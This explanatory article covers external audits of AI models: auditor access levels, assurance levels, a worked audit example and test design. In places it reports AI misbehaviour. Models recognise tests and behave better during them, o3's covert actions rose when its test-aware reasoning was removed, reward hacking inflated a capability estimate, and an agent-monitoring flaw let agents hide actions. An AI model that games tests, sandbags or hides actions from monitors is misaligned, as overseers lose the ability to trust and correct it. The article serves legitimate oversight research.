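# External audits of AI models and the human judgement they rest on

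## What an external audit of an AI model is

An external audit of an AI model is a systematic, evidence-based examination of the model, or of its developer's claims about it, by an organisation independent of the developer. Most audits cover large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each new model themselves and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. An outside auditor checks those results or runs its own tests. The auditor may examine whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, or how often it gives wrong answers that could hurt someone.

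Human judgement shapes the many audit results that are reported as percentages and look like plain measurements. Someone chooses which claim to test, writes the questions, decides what counts as a bad answer and judges whether the final number supports the claim.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Writers often use "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, counting how many of a chatbot's answers are wrong is evaluation, while checking a system card's claim that the developer had doctors review 5,000 answers is verification. Assessment covers either activity or both.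 An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

For the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a third party must do the work and have deep, secure access to non-public information. They say auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they count one outside review of a risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are) among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit more broadly, as any systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically one that measures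 a system against standards set in advance. It includes researchers and civil-society groups among external auditors. The broader definition is more practical, since most outside scrutiny of AI models would not meet the stricter one.

The word "audit" may also lead people to expect too much. Accountants call this problem the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

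Audits also differ in who performs them and for whom. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design third-party audits of AI, divides them into three types. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone working for it, examines the product, usually to check that the supplier has kept to the terms. An example would be a public agency testing a facial recognition system for bias before buying it. Third-party auditors are at least nominally independent and typically work to standards set in advance.

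When a developer hires a consultant to examine its own model, some people would call the result a third-party audit, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that the payment arrangement may disqualify it as external oversight. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), studies of early audits found many "external" ones in which the developer had picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. Audits therefore vary in how independent they are, and more independent auditors tend to know less about the model. Outsiders bring expertise and methods that a company may lack (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026), but an outsider who has no agreement with the developer sees little more than any customer does.

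### Who carries out audits

A few nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long and complex a task a model can finish on its own. It also assesses developers' own arguments. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Apollo Research looks for deception, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. SecureBio tests how much a model knows about dangerous biology.

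Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, chiefly for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Among commercial firms, Irregular specialises in testing a model's hacking skills, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how easily users can get round its safeguards. Academics mostly work with publicly available versions and study a wide range of topics, including the quality of the tests. Journalists usually start after release and examine how a system has affected people. *Outsider Oversight* credits academics, journalists and nonprofits with a critical part in exposing the weaknesses of AI systems, but notes that their work is not conventionally called auditing.

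### A short history

In one of the best-known early audits, the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and in 2016 reported systematic bias against defendants of colour. Similar findings in other sectors increased demand for audits of algorithms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testing of language models before their release began in earnest with GPT-4 in early 2023, when OpenAI started to give independent teams early versions. One of those teams belonged to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation group became METR later that year. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces the center's caution that it could not reliably judge the risks of the released GPT-4 without testing the final version and training it further itself. It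 also includes METR's description of its early work as informal pilots without formal access commitments.

Britain set up its institute in November 2023. An international network followed a year later. It now has ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, and in 2026 it issued guidance on evaluation under its present name, abbreviated as NAAIMES (2026). The US government reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Most outside testing still went through an external interface to the model. That began to change in 2026, after what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as short pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, six METR researchers had employee-level access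 at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Outsiders with this kind of access are known as embedded evaluators.

### One audit from claim to report

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a general-purpose chatbot and states in its system card that fewer than 1 in 100 of the chatbot's answers to health questions contain advice that could cause serious harm. A nonprofit auditor sets out to check this claim.

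Before anyone can test the claim, someone has to decide what counts as serious harm and whether a question about diet is a health question. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that audits test into three groups: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. The chatbot claim fits none of them neatly, because it concerns how often the model errs in ordinary use, and the playbook leaves claims about a model's tendencies for further work. The auditor's staff decide that the claim covers questions from adults about symptoms and medicines, and that "harm" means harm to a person who follows the answer.

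The auditor next needs access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the chatbot questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written intermediate reasoning. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its internal activity as it answers. Brundage and colleagues separately list the material around a model, such as training data, documentation and logs. Black-box access is probably enough for this claim, but the auditor also asks for a sample of real health questions with the names removed. Someone at the company must decide whether to hand over the sample, and if the company refuses, someone at the auditor must decide whether the audit can still answer the question.

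Suppose the company agrees. The auditor assembles 600 questions. Too many about rare drug interactions would raise the error rate and too many about the common cold would lower it, so doctors on the team try to match the mixture in the sample. They rewrite questions that already appear on the internet, because the model's training data may have included them with their answers. They also write the rubric, the criteria assessors use to score answers. It classes an answer as seriously harmful if a patient who followed it would probably need hospital treatment or would put off urgent care. The doctors argue about correct answers that omit an important warning, and decide to count them as seriously harmful when the omission could delay urgent care.

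Running the model involves two choices that can change the result. The first is the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model during a test. A chatbot that can search the web may give better medical answers than the same model without search, so the auditor copies the setup that customers use. The second is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance or worst behaviour. A tester could press the chatbot after each cautious reply until it named a dose. That would suit a claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice, but it would overstate how often it does so in everyday conversations, so here the auditor asks each question once, as a customer might. Testing claims about what a model can do at its best should involve far more effort. OpenAI's playbook cites a hacking test by the UK institute in which raising the amount of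 text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%. The score was still rising at the largest amount tested.

The chatbot answers 560 of the questions and declines the other 40, advising the user to see a doctor. The auditor has to decide whether to count those 40 as safe answers or exclude them. She counts them as safe, because the developer's claim was about what users receive, and makes a note to say so in the report.

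Two doctors then score all 600 replies separately. Both flag the same 6 as seriously harmful, and the first flags 3 more while the second flags 8 others. Their inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent assessors give the same score, is 98%, but it is that high only because nearly all the replies are plainly fine. Of the 17 replies that either doctor flagged, they agree on 6. A third doctor reviews the 11 disputed replies and finds 3 of them seriously harmful, which brings the total to 9.

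Many auditors would hand much of this reading to an automated grader, usually another language model that scores outputs. People still have to check the grader's work, and their checks can change a result substantially. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it estimated from the raw scores that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Counting only the legitimate successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

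In the invented audit, 9 harmful answers out of 600 make a rate of 1.5%. That is above the developer's 1%, but a different set of 600 questions would have produced a somewhat different figure. Wilson's method, a standard formula for estimating proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 2.8%, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the sample. Since 1% lies inside that range, the audit neither confirms nor refutes the claim. If the third doctor had been stricter and judged 8 of the disputed answers harmful instead of 3, the total would have been 14, the rate 2.3% and the interval about 1.4% to 3.9%. The developer's 1% would then have been outside the interval, and the auditor could reasonably have called the claim false.

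So one doctor's view of five borderline answers can reverse the finding. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this, because it accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn and treats every score as correct. More questions would narrow the interval but would not make the doctors agree. If the measured rate stayed at 1.5%, the auditor would need about 1,600 questions to put the whole interval above 1%, and the doctors would have to read a thousand more answers. Somebody has to decide whether to spend the money, and whether the doubt should count against the developer or the public if the evidence stays inconclusive.

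The last decisions concern the report. OpenAI's playbook recommends that it state the claim, the exact system tested, the time and computing effort allowed, the elicitation method and the checks for distortions such as reward hacking. The auditor must still choose how to summarise the result at the top. "The auditor found no proof that the claim is false" and "the measured rate was 50% higher than the developer claimed" are both accurate summaries of the same 9 answers, but they would lead to very different news coverage. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit, which leaves the choice to whoever writes the report.

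Readers then have to judge how well the finding applies outside the test. The company may update the chatbot a month later, and patients may ask things that no doctor on the team thought of. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test settings, though Mallen also thought the findings can be very meaningful. A careful auditor would therefore state which version it tested, on what dates, and what change to the product would make the result outdated.

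## What auditors can see, and how much it matters

Black-box access was enough to check the claim about the health chatbot. But an auditor has to see things that customers don't to find out whether a model could help build a weapon once someone got past its safeguards, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The developer usually decides how much of this she may see.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor find out

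Anyone can test the public product, which shows how the finished service responds to customers but reveals less about the underlying model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that filters around the model can hide its abilities, and that query limits can leave the auditor with too few answers for a reliable estimate. The auditor also can't be sure which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues list, among the obstacles evaluators face, providers that switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy.

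Before release, a developer can let an auditor's software send the model thousands of questions through a programming interface (API). The auditor can find out whether the version about to launch has a dangerous ability or an obvious fault while the developer still has time to act. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access of this kind the minimum that an audit needs. They argued that it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, and that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The second claim is weaker now, because newer models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Black-box testing also depends heavily on the auditor's imagination, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

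When a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or have been trained to refuse. Auditors can tell which by testing a version without safeguards. Developers can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain questions and answers. They can also supply a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse. Testing such a version shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. It is little use for judging ordinary behaviour, so the chatbot's auditor would have learned almost nothing from it about the developer's 1%.

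Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a task or held back, whether it deceived someone deliberately, and whether it noticed it was being tested. Researchers who can edit this text, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, can also run experiments on it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one on o3, from a joint project with OpenAI. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

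Deeper access begins with the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor can use these to estimate how often the model would give a bad answer, instead of asking the same question many times and counting the bad ones. Some developers might also permit fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the auditor chooses. Fine-tuning shows whether a little extra training would bring out an ability that the model normally doesn't display. This matters most for models that customers can retrain themselves.

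Activations, the numbers that pass through a model's layers, can reveal things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic checked how often its Mythos Preview model recognised that it was in a test. According to Apollo Research, the model mentioned this in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time, while methods that read the activations found signs of it 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. An outside auditor who can't repeat such an experiment has to accept the developer's account. Full access to the weights also gives auditors gradients, which show how a small change in an input would change the output. A computer can use them to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, which is more efficient than trial and error.

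If the chatbot's auditor had had access to the training data, she could have checked whether the model had already seen her questions instead of rewriting them as a precaution. Auditors can also use training data to help decide what to test, since a model trained on many virology papers should be asked harder questions about viruses. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data.

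Auditors need access to documents and staff to learn whether a company follows its own rules. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that watches the company's own AI agents. They could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Questioning a finished model would not have uncovered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Conversations with employees also help. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group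 Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The usual labels for these kinds of access mean different things in different papers. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's raw reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as gray-box. Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data is gray-box in the first scheme and "outside-the-box" in the second, which uses that label for the material around the model. An audit report is therefore more informative if it lists what the auditor could do than if it only gives a label.

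A lack of time also limits audits. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the auditor tested.

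The same code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and lists three standards for it: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues map the state-of-the-art standard to gray-box access and substantial information. Apollo Research goes further, recommending that outside evaluators of deceptive behaviour get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose.

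### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor has to take on trust whatever she can't see. Brundage and colleagues used this idea to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels don't grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
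|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements; that documents match practice; that no undisclosed systems exist | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of training logs, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical; that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
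| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, any relevant employee | That the monitoring works; that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat; that well-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

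In the chatbot example, an AAL-1 auditor would generally accept the company's word that the version she tested is the one patients use. At AAL-2 she would check, for instance by comparing statistical signatures of the two versions. She would also rerun some of the company's internal tests, which could reveal that it had published only its favourable results. Neither level is likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. That requires an AAL-3 audit, and even that might miss a very skilled fraud.

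AAL-1 matched the best practice of early 2026. The deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of combined API testing with reasoning traces, a helpful-only model, a few non-public documents, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on certain points. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They loosely estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Some arrangements from late 2026 resemble AAL-2 in part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research has since accused OpenAI of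 withholding promised access, which OpenAI disputes.

Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels out of reach for three reasons. The hardest problem is that an auditor can study everything a company hands over and still not know what it kept back. Small acts, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. One remedy would be to account for all the company's computing power, so that no large training run could go unnoticed, but the methods for doing that are immature. The second problem, familiar from arms control, is that the facts that would reassure an outsider are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its system and reveal nothing else, are a partial answer, but they are still too slow for the largest models. The third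 problem is that a conclusion can go out of date overnight, so the auditor would have to monitor constantly.

Higher levels on this scale always involve more access. That seems sensible for catching fraud, but the scale doesn't show how much a given piece of access improves the answer to a particular question.

### From argument to measurement

For years, the importance of auditors' access was mainly a matter of argument. In 2021, Google told the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called that claim unsubstantiated and argued against it. They compared a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its code.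 Test questions chosen by people miss failures that those people don't anticipate, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). An auditor who sees only final answers can't study the model apart from its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, most publicly known voluntary audits had been black-box. The paper explained which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but did not measure how much an auditor's answers would improve with more access.

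Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran that experiment on three audit tasks. In place of human auditors they used probes, which are small neural networks that learn to perform an audit from labelled examples. They varied three resources: the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it got, and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), which stood in for computing power. Access started with the model's final output, then extended to the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then to the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

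The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. Written out, it is

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) on invented data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries, and the researchers measured the average error of its estimates. Larger probes cut that error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

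Simple statistics would predict this, because the gap is defined by the outputs. Suppose an auditor just compares the average yes-or-no predictions for two groups, where about half the answers are yes. The standard error of her estimate is about 0.5 with 4 queries, which makes the estimate worthless, and about 0.1 with 100. Her main problem is having too few answers, and seeing inside the model does little to fix that.

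In the second task, the developer could cheat by returning the model's response to a different case from the one requested, as if a bank reported its decision on another applicant. The researchers chose a substitute that was similar to the original case and had a plausible score but the opposite decision. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and allowed up to 1,400 queries per model. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

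When the probe had only the final decision, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over query and probe sizes, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is better than guessing but far from dependable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Beyond the very smallest sizes, larger probes rarely helped.

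The third task used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to detect whether a reply was a lie. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

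Access mattered most here as well, though nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer given to the probe. On average that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 example conversations added about 0.17 without hidden layers and only 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma would therefore underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

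The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. On one new kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training examples often made these results slightly worse, and for some kinds of lies so did more access. Most likely, the probes had learned the features of one kind of lie too closely. An auditor looking for a kind of deception that nobody has catalogued faces much the same problem.

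### What the exchange rate means

Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, queries and computing power. Each of their curves joins all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade one combination for the other. If more of a resource never moves her to a curve of higher quality, it doesn't help her with that task.

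Averaged over the four models, lie detection reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer. An auditor denied access to the layer would therefore need more than 30 times as many conversations to match the first score. Using both the layer and 3,000 conversations gave 0.98. Mistral was an exception, since extra conversations could make up for the missing layers. For the fairness gap, the useful trade-off was between queries and probe size. For manipulation, no number of queries raised a probe that saw only the final decision above chance.

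These rates could inform a negotiation, but they aren't suitable for copying into a contract. They come from trained probes, not human auditors. A person would notice something odd, think of an explanation and choose the next question accordingly, while the probes used queries the researchers drew in advance. A probe also needs many examples with known answers, which an auditor investigating an unreleased model seldom has. Goyal and colleagues describe the measured performance as a lower bound, since another method might do better with the same resources.

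The classifiers in the first two tasks were also tiny. Each took five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 parameters, while the probes examining them had up to 200,000. In a real audit, the model is far larger than any tool the auditor can use to examine it. The third task used models of realistic size, but only one type of audit and lies from a ready-made collection. None of the tasks gave the probe access to the weights, training data, documents or staff, so the study can't show how much that access would help.

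The results partly support the 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues. Manipulation is the strongest evidence for it, because an auditor who saw only final decisions could not detect the cheating at all. On the fairness gap, however, the output-only auditor did nearly as well as the others once she had enough queries, which is a counterexample to any blanket rule. Goyal and colleagues did not test the central worries of 2024, which were rare failures and dormant abilities that only fine-tuning brings out. In a separate exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. Setting access according to the claim being audited fits this evidence better than using a single rule for every audit.

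### Why developers restrict access

Developers' main reasons for limiting auditors' access are trade secrets, privacy and the risk that someone will copy the model. Copying is a risk even when outsiders have only an API, through which they have extracted training data and worked out characteristics of a model. They can also train a cheaper model to imitate its answers, a process called distillation. Word probabilities reveal more, and researchers have used them to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier still. Privacy is a concern because training data and users' conversations may contain personal information.

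Auditors can create risks. A dishonest auditor could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak the weaknesses they found. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Developers also have to assign employees to supervise auditors, and a long audit can delay a release.

Developers can reduce most of these drawbacks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model that stays on the developer's servers, so that they never hold a copy of the weights. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. Neither measure stops people from remembering what they saw, and The Straits Times reports that companies fear evaluators will take such knowledge to rivals.

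Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors need secrecy too, because their test questions stay useful only if the developer doesn't see them. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on the evaluation data. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip that neither side can look into, could protect both parties' secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried them together, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

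Apollo Research suggests a simpler arrangement, in which an independent reviewer examines the sensitive material and publishes only the conclusion. That would protect the developer's secrets, but readers could not check the reasoning and would have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

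## How the tests are built and run

Once an auditor has access to a model, she has to turn the developer's claim into a test that could prove it wrong. OpenAI's playbook has three kinds of claim, about ability, comparison and safeguards. Each needs a different setup, and a setup that is fair for one can give misleading results for another.

### Matching the setup to the claim

To test a developer's claim that its new model can't break into a company's network on its own, an auditor has to try hard to make the attack succeed, because the claim is about the most the model can do. OpenAI recommends using the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work to keep the important parts within the model's limited working memory. An auditor who left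 compaction out would have underestimated the model.

If the developer claims only that the model hacks better than its predecessor, testing both models the same way matters more than getting the best possible performance from each. The auditor keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both, and uses either one harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this when it estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The institute uses a simple harness and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the cap recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

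An auditor testing a claim that safeguards hold first has to decide who the attacker is. OpenAI advises using the strongest attack that this opponent could credibly make, including any custom software, within a stated budget. A test with simple prompts supports only a claim about resistance to simple prompts, while an unrealistically large budget can make the danger look greater than it is. People have to estimate a credible attacker's budget, because no formula determines it.

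### Choosing the tasks

The international network NAAIMES begins its guidance for outside evaluators by telling them to state exactly which ability they want to measure and what they are leaving out, then explain why their tasks represent that ability. Many will start from public benchmarks. NAAIMES says they should read the questions themselves and check that the best models don't all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. It also warns that wanting to grade automatically can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily.

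The source of the test conversations can change an audit's conclusion. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured how often its models followed the company's hacking policy in two sets of difficult conversations. On invented conversations, GPT-5.5 complied 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 97.3%. On conversations from real use, GPT-5.5 complied 92.8% of the time, a decline from GPT-5.4's 96.4% that an auditor with only the invented set would have missed.

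OpenAI chose both sets to be hard, so neither shows how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details and has the new model rewrite the last reply. It acknowledges that people's use of the product changes over time and that it can't fully reconstruct the original circumstances. An outside auditor can use this method only if the developer shares the conversations. Auditors may also have too little time for a broad assessment. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model after agreeing to do it in five business days, and then got four.

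Experts have to write or check the tests for specialised dangers. The UK institute's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model tries to attack, built around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords. They leave out many features of real networks, including defensive tools, so a successful attack is weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-defended company. Biological dangers are even harder to test, because a realistic task could itself be dangerous. OpenAI consulted independent experts on four scenarios involving novel biological threats, and later developed six proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous work. It doesn't publish the scenarios, since they might help an attacker, so most readers can't judge how good the proxies are.

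Experts also estimate how hard a task is, and these estimates feed into the time horizons. The UK institute once estimated that its 32-step attack on a corporate network would take 14 hours of expert work, and later changed the estimate to about 20.

English-only tests can miss weaknesses in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though both models stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. In several languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions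 anyway. Literal translation wasn't enough, partly because English names in a translated prompt make an unnatural mix of languages. The institutes ran the tests only once per language, so small differences between languages may be noise.

One run can be misleading because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict on 20 answers to each prompt. A single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. More runs don't make up for too few questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a method in 2026 for estimating how a model would do on similar questions outside a benchmark.

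The auditor must also decide how to combine the results of the runs. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts per task in one set of challenges, while the tests in a report on Google's Gemini allowed 5 to 30 depending on complexity. Counting a task as solved after one success makes sense when testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can try again. The average success rate is a better measure for a product that customers have to rely on.

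Auditors who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model should not report its score on the questions they used for the adjustments. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A test of 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. If a model got about half of 25 questions right, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 32% to 68%.

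### How harness and budget change the result

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, the corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the budget tenfold produced gains of up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them.

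Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best run in that study finished 22 of the 32 steps. Later models completed the whole attack, but none did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

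UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern in shorter hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. An average run with the 50-million limit cost around $10, so running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model.

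Giving every model the same low token budget can also hide part of the difference between them. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. For the most advanced models, the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Across the past year's releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

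More computing doesn't always improve a model's results. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. According to the institute, extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written. The auditor of the health chatbot could therefore spend her money on more questions rather than more tokens.

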